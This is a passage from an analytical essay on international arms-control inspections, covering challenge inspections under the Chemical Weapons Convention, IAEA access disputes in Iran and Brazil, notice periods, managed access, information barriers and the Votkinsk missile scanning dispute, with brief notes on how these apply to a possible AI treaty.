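The alternative is to require the Council to approve each inspection. TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria* reports that the Council has 41 seats and usually needs a two-thirds majority to make a decision. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, while approving one by the usual majority would take 28. Suppose that 15 members favour an inspection, 14 oppose it and 12 take no side. The inspection goes ahead under the actual rule because the opponents are 17 votes short of stopping it, but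 it would fail under an approval rule because the supporters are 13 votes short.

The difference comes mostly from the 12 members who abstain. Governments often prefer not to take sides between a powerful accuser and a powerful suspect, and under the chemical weapons rule their abstentions help the inspectors. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, abstentions help the suspect, because at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for an on-site inspection before it can proceed.

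An approval rule does protect states from harassment, since a government could otherwise use challenge inspections to pry into a rival's military bases or chemical industry. The chemical treaty deals with most of this risk after the inspection. The Council reviews each inspection for abuse by the requesting state and, if it finds any, considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. Host states may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Reviewing a request after the visit seems better if evidence can disappear in days, since a debate beforehand gives a guilty host time to clean up.

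### Why no state has asked for one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported to the Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or the related investigation of alleged use, since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

Events in Sudan do not appear to have changed this. In 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons during 2024, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 it told the Council that inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The United States could have requested a challenge inspection on its own. Member states are instead known to have used a milder part of Article IX, which lets them ask for clarification and gives the accused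 state ten days to reply. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that her staff had not yet received enough detail from Sudan. A French diplomatic note in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint clarification request of 5 March. That was probably the request to Sudan, in which case the ten days had run out about eight months before Dallafior's statement.

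OPCW staff explain the lack of requests by saying that the treaty's drafters designed these procedures for a different security environment. When concerns arose, governments asked instead for improvised missions, which the OPCW carried out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. This explanation is convincing for Britain and Germany, which wanted the inspectors there, but less so for Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers such a request after the April 2018 attack on the town of Douma, which killed about 43 people, and calls it "uncharted territory". British diplomats quoted by TRT World said that, more than a week after that attack, Russia and Syria had still not let the OPCW's improvised mission reach the sites.

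The treaty's terms suggest further reasons why a state might not request an inspection. It has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state gains a clean report and the accuser faces a review for abuse. A government that has made up its mind, as the United States had about Sudan, may think it has more to lose than to gain. States also don't want to be the first to discover that a determined host can refuse an inspection.

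### Does an unused right still deter?

The threat of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention might deter violations even though no state has ever requested one. A government that considered a secret chemical plant and dropped the idea for fear of inspectors would leave no trace in the OPCW's records. The number of requests could be zero because the threat deterred every violation or because it had no effect, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

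Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in April 2018 Britain's envoy to the OPCW said the organisation had recorded 390 allegations of banned chemical use there since 2014. Even if many were false, governments had ample grounds to request a challenge inspection, but none did. Another government watching this would reasonably think a request to inspect its own sites was less likely than it had assumed.

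A plant owner's estimate of the chance of a challenge inspection matters more than the quality of the inspectors. Suppose an inspection would expose a hidden plant 60% of the time. If the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will request one, the risk of exposure is 30%. If the owner puts the chance at 2%, the risk is 1.2%, and improving the inspectors' success rate to 90% raises it only to 1.8%.

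The OPCW has nevertheless kept preparing for challenge inspections. In the year to July 2025 it ran a challenge inspection workshop for 16 people, practised setting up a mobile laboratory and trained inspectors with live chemical agents. Its members have done less. By May 2025, 51 of them had not named the airports or other entry points that inspection teams would use, 20 had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies a team could use. These gaps are procedural, but they could delay the first challenge inspection, and they suggest that few governments expect one.

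The right to request an inspection probably deters a little, and more against a hidden factory in peacetime than against the use of chlorine in a war. A factory stays in one place, and a government without powerful allies can't be sure that its neighbours will keep choosing not to request an inspection. The record since 2013 gives little reason to think that the unused right has restrained anyone in wartime. A single request would do more to restore the threat than further training, even if the inspection found nothing.

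### Visits by invitation at Parchin

Inspectors who have no right they can use to enter a site can still ask the state to let them in voluntarily. The Additional Protocol lets a state offer more access than the protocol requires, and the IAEA must make every reasonable effort to act on a state's request for a visit. The agency calls these voluntary visits "transparency visits". The best-known example involved Iran's Parchin complex, near Tehran.

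Iran's Parchin site makes ammunition, rockets and high explosives. It has hundreds of buildings and test sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant the IAEA Further Access to Parchin* (2005). In January 2005 Iran let inspectors into one of four possible areas, where they had free access to five buildings and could take environmental samples. Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005) reported that Iran allowed another visit on 1 November, while it was trying to avoid a referral to the Security Council.

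The IAEA had to ask for access because its rights depend on a link to nuclear material. The agency acknowledged in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) that without such a link it had only limited authority to investigate possible weapons work. A test of conventional explosives for a nuclear bomb design, for example, might involve no uranium. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time but had not ratified it, so access under the Protocol also depended on Iran's goodwill.

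The inspectors saw nothing unusual in the buildings they visited in November, and the samples showed no nuclear material. According to an IAEA brief (2006), the visit was meant to provide assurance that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity "at that site", but the inspectors saw only a few of its hundreds of buildings, too few to support that conclusion. The agency's officials had already learned the limits of partial access in North Korea, where they walked through the upper storey of a building without discovering that it had a lower one.

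The host also decides how long voluntary access lasts. On 4 February 2006 the Board asked Iran for more transparency, including access to certain military workshops, and the IAEA reported Iran's case to the Security Council. Two days later Iran suspended all its voluntary measures, including the Additional Protocol, and told the agency to schedule inspectors only under the ordinary safeguards agreement. Inspectors could still visit the declared plants covered by that agreement, but they again needed Iran's permission to visit Parchin. In September 2015, nearly ten years later, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, visited Parchin to look into the same suspicions. Bangor Daily News' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site, IAEA says* (2015) reported that this time Iran had helped take the samples, under an arrangement that was not public.

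## Notice, delay and refusal

Iran could delay access to Parchin for as long as it liked because the inspectors had no usable right to enter and could only ask. Inspectors with a right of entry usually still have to give notice, which gives the host some time. The host can use that time to find an escort and cover its trade secrets, or to clear evidence from a room if it is cheating. A host that needs longer can dispute the request, and as a last resort it can refuse.

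### Notice under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If inspectors are visiting a nuclear site for a routine or ad hoc inspection, or to check a plant's design, they need to give only two hours' notice to look at another place on that site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives both figures for the protocol in general. The British text, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2024), has the same figures and also allows less than two hours in exceptional circumstances.

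Notice gives the host information as well as time. It must be in writing and include the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors will do. If inspectors give notice that they will swab the benches in a particular laboratory, a guilty host learns which benches to scrub. The IAEA normally has to hear the state's explanation of a discrepancy first, so the host may have known for weeks which building was under suspicion.

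### Five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors can reach any site through a challenge inspection, but not quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the following time limits for an undeclared site, counted from the team's arrival at the airport or other point of entry.

| Hours | Latest point at which it must happen |
|---|---|
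| −12 | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, and inspectors take over the watch on exits |
| 108 | The host gives access inside the perimeter |

A host that gets the minimum 12 hours' notice and uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors outside for 120 hours, or five days. Most of that time is spent negotiating the perimeter, which can take up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. Getting the team there can take 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree, the host's perimeter prevails, but it must include the whole area that the accusing state asked for, so the host cannot use the negotiation to exclude a building.

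Inspectors can enter declared sites sooner than undeclared ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, lists 27 hours for entry to a declared site if the host accepts the perimeter, with 24 hours to reach the site and three for a briefing. The guide's timeline also shows inspectors reaching an undeclared site within 24 hours if nobody disputes the perimeter, but the guide's text and the treaty both allow 36.

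Because inspectors enter late, the treaty restricts what can leave the site in the meantime. While they wait at the perimeter, they may photograph traffic, check departing lorries and take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide. The accusing state can also withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the team arrives, so its first request need only give the size and type of site and the nature of the concern.

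These precautions leave two gaps. For the first 24 hours after the host learns the location, it does not have to record what leaves, and for up to another 24 hours it keeps the record itself. Even after the inspectors take over, they are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so they would probably stop a lorry carrying a chemical reactor vessel but could miss a hard drive in someone's coat.

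### Two hours at a centrifuge plant

Inspectors can enter the halls of some uranium enrichment plants on two hours' notice. In these plants, thousands of centrifuges, piped together in groups called cascades, spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Reactor fuel is typically up to 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90% or more, but the same centrifuges can produce both if the operator re-pipes the cascades so that one feeds the next.

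Inspectors need to see the pipes to rule this out, but the hall also contains the technology a country would need to build its own enrichment plant. In the early 1980s, the inspectorates and the states with centrifuge technology worked on this conflict in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. An American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), described the floor among the centrifuges as both the most useful place for inspectors and the place where they would learn the most technology. The paper narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and degrees of access to ten strategies. Some let inspectors carry detectors through the hall, and others put monitors on the roof. In one, plant staff would take sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside. That visit would need hardly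 any notice, because the inspector would see nothing sensitive. This suggests that hosts want notice partly to hide technology that inspectors don't need to see.

The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) describe in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. The IAEA notifies the national authorities four to 14 times a year, at moments the country cannot predict, and typically asks to enter the hall within two hours. Inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs, which stay at the plant under a joint seal. They also look for unreported equipment for feeding in or drawing off uranium, and may take swabs.

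Two hours looks like a sensible compromise, because re-piping is slow. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, estimated that an operator could perhaps re-pipe a plant and produce its first bomb's worth of uranium "in days". An operator who needed days to re-pipe a plant could hardly reverse the work in two hours, although that would be enough time to cover a control panel.

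The interval between visits is a bigger weakness than the notice. The IAEA aims to detect a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month of its production, according to Durst and colleagues. Fourteen visits a year come 26 days apart on average, which roughly meets that aim, but four visits a year come 91 days apart. Goldston and colleagues calculated that a large commercial plant with one of its eight units re-piped, and ten days' ordinary output in store, could make about 17 bombs' worth a month. They proposed instruments to monitor the plant continuously and trigger a visit when something looked wrong. An operator could evade the simpler ones by announcing that a unit was shut for maintenance, so they also suggested remote seals, cameras and gas detectors to detect someone opening the pipes.

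Some countries don't allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so an operator there can count on an undisturbed weekend.

### When notice defeats an inspection

Whether notice matters depends on how long the host needs to remove the evidence. Let *W* be the host's total warning and *R* the time it needs to remove a particular kind of evidence. The warning has three parts:

*W* = questions before the request + formal notice + delay after the inspectors arrive

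Some evidence will remain when inspectors enter if *R* is longer than *W*, but if *R* is shorter, the host can remove it all and the inspection will find nothing. A visit to a centrifuge hall on two hours' notice gives *W* = 2 hours, if no questions come first. A contested challenge inspection gives *W* = 12 + 108 = 120 hours.

The table below uses invented removal times to compare how much of three kinds of evidence a host could remove. It assumes the host works at a steady pace, so the share removed is *W* divided by *R*, up to 100%. The last column uses 24 days, the limit the 2015 Iran nuclear deal set for settling a dispute over access.

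| Evidence | Time to remove | 2 hours' warning | 24 hours | 120 hours | 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital records | 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Paper records | 10 hours | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Movable equipment | 48 hours | 4% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Uranium traces | 60 days | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 40% |

How much partial removal helps the host also depends on what is being removed. Inspectors need only a few surviving particles to show that uranium was present, so a host that has cleaned 40% of a building has achieved very little. Half a set of machines may be enough to show what a workshop was for. With paper, though, a host will burn the most incriminating files first, so the 20% it can destroy in two hours may include everything that matters.

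Uranium traces last because the gas in an enrichment plant, uranium hexafluoride, reacts with moisture in the air and leaves solid particles wherever it escapes. Inspectors can use these particles to detect activity that a state has not declared. In January 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to nearly 84% at an Iranian plant after Iran had failed to declare a change there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). But the particles come only from gas that has already flowed through the pipes. Goldston and colleagues note that an operator who has just begun re-piping would release uranium no more enriched than the plant's normal product, so a swab would show nothing unusual.

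The model's weakness is that a determined host can shorten *R* by putting equipment on wheels, lining a room with sheeting that staff can strip out, or rehearsing the clearance. A treaty's notice period stays the same while the host practises, which is a reason to set it well below the best current estimate of *R*. For digital records, no realistic notice is short enough, so inspectors need copies that the host cannot alter or other evidence to check the records against. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, includes a draft AI treaty. Its *Article XI Dispute Resolution* gives an accused state five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time in the chemical convention, because digital developments spread quickly. Five days is still 120 times the hour that the table gives for deleting records.

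### The 24-day procedure in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), gave the IAEA a fixed timetable, which it lacked elsewhere, for disputes over suspicious undeclared sites. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* set out the steps.

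1. The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran to clarify it. This step has no deadline.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy the agency, it requests access. The two sides then have 14 days to resolve the matter.
3. If they fail, the dispute goes to a Joint Commission, which has seven days to decide what Iran must do. The decision needs five votes out of eight.
4. Iran has three days to carry out the decision.

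The eight members were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The JCPOA's *Annex 4 Joint Commission* made consensus the normal rule, which would have let Iran veto an inspection of itself. The five-vote rule was an exception that let the five Western members approve access over the objections of Iran, Russia and China, but only if all five agreed. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four Western members were one vote short of the five needed.

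The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that even a vote in the IAEA's favour did not have to give the agency access. The Commission would "advise" on the "necessary means" for settling the concern, in the wording quoted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Supporters still thought this was a considerable gain. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, published by an Iranian-American advocacy group, argued that no other international instrument gave the IAEA a similar procedure for forcing access. North Korea's case supports the comparison, because the special inspection request there never got inspectors into the two sites. In Iran, the IAEA could still request access within 24 hours, and the 24-day timetable applied only if Iran objected.

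Critics focused on the questions and Iran's reply, which had no deadline. Owen Alterman, in an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, wrote that the 24 days started only with the request for access, which came after this exchange. A letter in The Washington Times (2015) argued that inspections could therefore stall for months, and asked what would happen if the Commission could not reach a majority.

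The deal's general dispute procedure could then add more time. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* counted 78 days in all. The stages shown in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* add up to 50 days before anyone notifies the Security Council, or 74 including the initial 24 days. The parties could extend the stages, so the process could take longer than either total. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure over Iranian violations on 14 January 2020. The parties extended the timetable nine days later, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February.

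Each side's argument suits a different kind of evidence. Twenty-four days is probably too short to clean uranium out of a building where people have worked with it for years. But it is enough time to move equipment and destroy records, which may be almost the only evidence of some work on a bomb, such as computer modelling or tests with conventional explosives. The critics were right that inspectors had little chance of catching Iran doing that kind of work under this procedure. They were less persuasive when they treated the procedure as a retreat, since the usual alternative was a dispute with no end date. The lack of a time limit on the first step was a worse defect, and the negotiators could have fixed it by adding one more deadline.

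### What makes refusal costly

When an agreement sets a deadline for access, a host that delays past it has refused. North Korea faced no deadline when it left the IAEA's informal request unanswered in 1992. A host that is still keeping inspectors outside more than 108 hours into a challenge inspection has broken the treaty. The consequences of refusal are a substantive matter, and a guilty host will refuse whenever they are less severe than those of being caught.

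The mildest consequence of refusing access is a duty to offer an alternative. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. It must also allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional obligations permit, and may not use those obligations to conceal a violation. The Additional Protocol has similar clauses. Under such clauses, a host must still address the concern after refusing access. An honest host can often do this with little effort, but a guilty one can stall by offering one unhelpful alternative after another, so these clauses work best with a time limit.

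Inspectors can also put a refusal on the record. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires the final report on a challenge inspection to assess the access and cooperation that the team received, so inspectors whom the host kept out cannot report only that they found nothing. The report goes to every member state, and the Executive Council reviews it and can recommend action to the full conference of members.

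A stronger consequence is a formal finding that the inspecting body cannot verify compliance, like the one against North Korea in 1993. A long gap in verification can help justify such a finding, even without a dramatic refusal. After the military attacks on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them.

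Referral to a higher body brings the dispute to governments that can impose penalties. Goldston and colleagues describe how this might work if a centrifuge plant turned inspectors away. The IAEA's safeguards department would first try to settle the matter, then the agency's head would contact the country's foreign minister, and finally the Board could meet at a few hours' notice. They expect that prospect to deter operators. It probably does deter a government that cares about its standing with the Board, but North Korea still refused access after its case was referred.

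Hosts sometimes grant access without conceding that they were obliged to. When Iran and the IAEA settled a dispute over two sites in August 2020, their joint statement called Iran's decision to open them voluntary, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran agree on access to nuclear sites*. At the time, Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which already provides for such access. The wording helped secure access for inspectors, but it also let Iran treat access as a favour the next time they asked.

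The harshest term would be to presume that a refusal is a violation unless the host proves otherwise. The Additional Protocol is more favorable to the host. Under the British text, the IAEA may not draw any conclusion about a question or inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it.

How fair it would be to presume a refusing host guilty depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose inspectors ask to visit 1,000 sites, 100 of which hide a violation, and 60 of those 100 hosts refuse. If 40% of the 900 honest hosts also refuse, because they fear for their trade secrets, there are 360 innocent refusals, and only 14% of all refusals come from guilty hosts. If the agreement protects secrets well enough that only 5% of honest hosts refuse, innocent refusals fall to 45 and the guilty share rises to 57%. Even then, an automatic presumption would wrongly condemn 45 hosts. It would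 be more reasonable to let hosts rebut the presumption by a fixed date, with any alternative evidence the inspectors accept.

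## What inspectors may see, measure, take away and report

Fewer honest hosts will refuse inspection if they can cover their secrets first. Under *managed access*, the host may shield sensitive things but must still let the inspectors answer the question that brought them to the site. Without that requirement, inspectors may leave without learning anything.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

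The convention's verification annex, in the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, lists ways for a host to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection. Among other things, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present
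- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site

Some of these measures limit inspectors much more than others. A sheet over a control panel hides very little, since nerve agent wouldn't be made inside one and inspectors can still see the covered object's size. Papers and computers are more of a problem, because once staff have cleared an office, inspectors can't tell whether they removed a customer list or a production log. Inspectors can negotiate for particular information, such as purchase records for one chemical, but they depend on the host to produce it.

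Random selection works better than it sounds. Take a building with 40 rooms, where the two sides agree that inspectors will enter ten of their own choice. If one room holds evidence, the inspectors have a 25% chance of picking it. If four rooms do, their chance of entering at least one is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

The host keeps three quarters of its rooms private, but it can't know in advance which ones. This works only if the inspectors choose which rooms to see so late that the host has no time to move anything.

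Restricting the analysis of samples to listed chemicals protects a company's recipes, because a full analysis would reveal everything in the sample. But a restricted analysis can't identify chemicals that aren't listed. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which was used to poison a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not listed until 2020, so a restricted analysis before then could have missed them.

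Inspectors must negotiate the extent of access to each place during the inspection, which may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

Hosts may also manage access during routine inspections of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, where inspectors are in a weaker position. A visit lasts at most 24 hours. Inspectors need the host's agreement on whether they can see records and how far they can go beyond the plants they came to inspect.

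### The duty to answer by other means

The convention requires a host that gives incomplete access to offer inspectors an alternative, and this duty also applies to anything the host covers. For example, the host might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, to show that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspicion.

This duty separates managed access from a plain restriction. If the staff of a suspected nerve agent plant covered a secret mixing device, they could let inspectors swab the drain underneath, which would probably show whether the plant had made nerve agent without revealing how the device works. If they locked the room and offered no alternative, the host state would breach the convention. Under a clause that simply put the room off limits, the state would not have to offer one.

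Article 7 of the model Additional Protocol contains a similar bargain for nuclear inspections. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets a state ask for managed access for three reasons: to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, meet safety or security requirements, and protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what it needs to do to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can also tell the IAEA in advance where it may want managed access, which should prevent some disputes when inspectors arrive.

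The chemical convention requires the host to make every reasonable effort, so a host that has done this has complied even if the inspectors are still unsure. Article 7 of the nuclear protocol is stronger on paper, because it doesn't permit an arrangement that leaves the IAEA unable to do its job. But the chemical text is probably more useful to inspectors facing a locked room, since it lists measures that both sides have already accepted.

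### Devices that show only yes or no

A host can't lift part of the shroud from a nuclear warhead. Inspectors who measured one freely could learn secrets of its design, and if they came from a country without nuclear weapons, the host would breach the NPT by letting them do so. An *information barrier* is a system of equipment and procedures meant to solve this problem. It measures a secret object, compares the data with a criterion agreed in advance, and displays only the unclassified answer.

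The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to verify classified forms of weapons material in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007, the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and one without had tried to collaborate in this field. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered device that tests for weapons-grade plutonium:

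1. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the object. Each form of plutonium has its own pattern.
2. The electronics use the pattern to work out the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.
3. They compare the ratio with an agreed threshold.
4. The device shows a pass or a fail, and the measurements stay inside.

Suppose the test requires a ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 above 10, a threshold invented for this example. Plutonium that is 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 and passes, while material with 60% and 25% has a ratio of 2.4 and fails. An inspector who sees a pass learns only that the ratio is above 10, and not the exact value, which the host may regard as secret.

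In autumn 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The team then modified the device to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised standard samples. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool and were unsure how to interpret its results for an unknown object. The team can check a pass in the laboratory against the sample's known composition, but nobody on the inspectors' side can do that for a sealed container.

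Even a correct pass proves little, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass as easily as a warhead. Delegates at a 2011 workshop in London discussed this "initialization problem" of how inspectors can know that the object entering the system is what the host claims. The device doesn't solve it, so inspectors also need seals, records of where the object has been, and some knowledge of the building.

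### Can both sides trust the same device?

The host worries that the device will store or transmit secret measurements, while the inspectors worry that it will show a pass regardless of what is in the box. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle the device, but only one can be.

Britain and Norway tried to reduce the problem by designing the device jointly and building it from standard commercial parts. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in instructions much closer to machine code, to see which version was easier to check. They concluded that convincing both sides that the equipment can be trusted, and then guarding it so that they stay convinced, is elaborate and time-consuming.

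Random choice can help here too. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the used one because it has processed secret data. If the host rigs a single device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 90% chance that they take it apart. Rigging all ten guarantees a false pass but gives the inspectors nine pieces of evidence. The method assumes that dismantling a device reveals tampering, but an altered chip can be very hard to spot. Someone could also swap the chosen device before the measurement. Equipment for examining AI model weights while keeping them secret would have the same problems.

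Norway and the United Kingdom also tested the access arrangements around such a device. In December 2010, Norwegian experts played inspectors under an imaginary treaty and visited a mock storage building for warhead parts at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Their hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

The visit went badly for the inspectors:

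- They received no building plans and could not move around freely, so they couldn't identify the routes by which someone might divert material.
- The hosts would not explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals or detector would work.
- They knew too little about the room to rule out a trick that would fool the detector.
- Fire and explosives rules shortened their time and made it harder to talk to each other.

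The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into dismantling a warhead, even though the hosts' instructions included demonstrating their own compliance with the treaty. Managed access can evidently fail even when no one is trying to cheat.

The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should exchange much more information before a visit and agree precise procedures. They thought improvised visits were unlikely to be of much use, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. Detailed procedural terms matter here because a duty to satisfy inspectors is hard to perform or enforce if nobody has worked out what would satisfy them.

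### Brazil's screened centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and did not want IAEA inspectors to see its centrifuges in full. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite) reports that Brazil considered the design commercially valuable because it used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil also reportedly feared that two hours' notice would not be enough time to cover the secret parts before each visit. Permanent screens would remove that worry but would hide the machines all the time.

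In April 2004 Brazil kept inspectors away from many centrifuge components and let them monitor only the uranium arriving and leaving, the Arms Control Association reported. Three inspectors returned on 19 October. They had accepted Brazil's limits for that one visit to find out whether the limits would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). This time they saw pipes and valves, but panels hid the other parts.

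The trial led to an agreement in principle, which Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced on 25 November. He expected it to allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite give some of the apparent terms. Brazil could screen the bearings in the first of four planned sections of the plant, but had to redesign the casings for the later ones. The plan also added surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

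Inspectors could then check that nobody had re-piped the cascades to make highly enriched uranium, that gas went in and out where Brazil said it did, and that the quantities added up. They could not examine a centrifuge closely enough to work out for themselves how much it could enrich, or where its design came from.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that if Brazil shielded the machines, inspectors could only measure the uranium going in and coming out, and calculate how much was missing. Every plant has some uranium stuck in its equipment, and at a plant as large as Resende the amount could be considerable. A 0.2% measurement error could also leave 2 kg unaccounted for at a plant that handled one tonne of uranium, and 200 kg at one that handled 100 tonnes.

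This is a good argument against relying on accounting alone, which is roughly what Brazil offered in April. It is weaker against the settlement, which gave inspectors more than the totals. The Wisconsin Project also suspected that Brazil was really hiding the origin of its centrifuges. If so, the screens may have hidden it. But the safeguards agreement gave inspectors the right to ask whether Brazil was diverting nuclear material, not who had designed the centrifuges, and the settlement dealt with diversion.

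Brazil had no Additional Protocol, so Article 7 did not apply. The two sides negotiated a similar result, with the plant's opening as an incentive. Inspectors have since kept visiting Brazilian plants. ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, reports in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it carried out inspections with the IAEA in both countries that year, some of them unannounced.

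### X-rays at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1990 over an X-ray machine. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and watched its exits, but they could not go in.

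The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles left the factory in similar canisters and similar railway wagons. As *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to count the stages, or detect the 20-centimetre difference in length, through the wall of a closed canister.

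The treaty let inspectors check for SS-20s by using imaging equipment on departing wagons and by having eight canisters a year opened at random. Until the imaging machine, called CargoScan, was ready, they had only the openings and external measurements. If the factory had shipped 50 missiles a year (an invented figure), five of them SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 60% chance of finding at least one.

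In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed, saying that some technical details did not match the memorandum on its use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they wanted to ensure that the machine photographed only as much of a missile as it needed to establish its dimensions. They also worried about how X-rays would affect solid fuel, as a former inspector recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

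On 1 March a missile came out of the factory, and the two sides held it in a building at the gate while their governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets opened its canister at the Americans' request, and inspectors with torches saw three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. The Soviets then shipped it without an X-ray, and later shipped two more missiles that the inspectors had examined only from the outside. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to his Soviet counterpart.

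Opening the first canister was a good substitute for a scan, because it showed which missile was inside. Measuring the other two from outside could not show this, since an SS-20's canister was much the same size. The Soviets had a legitimate secret to protect, but they withheld the scans of those two missiles without providing an equivalent. They used a procedural dispute, over whether the scanner was ready, to hold up a substantive right to images.

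Experts from both countries met at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes that answered the Soviet concerns. By the end of March the Americans were scanning departing missiles. The settlement let them determine whether each was an SS-20 but didn't entitle them to study the rest of its design. They still couldn't see what was happening inside the factory.

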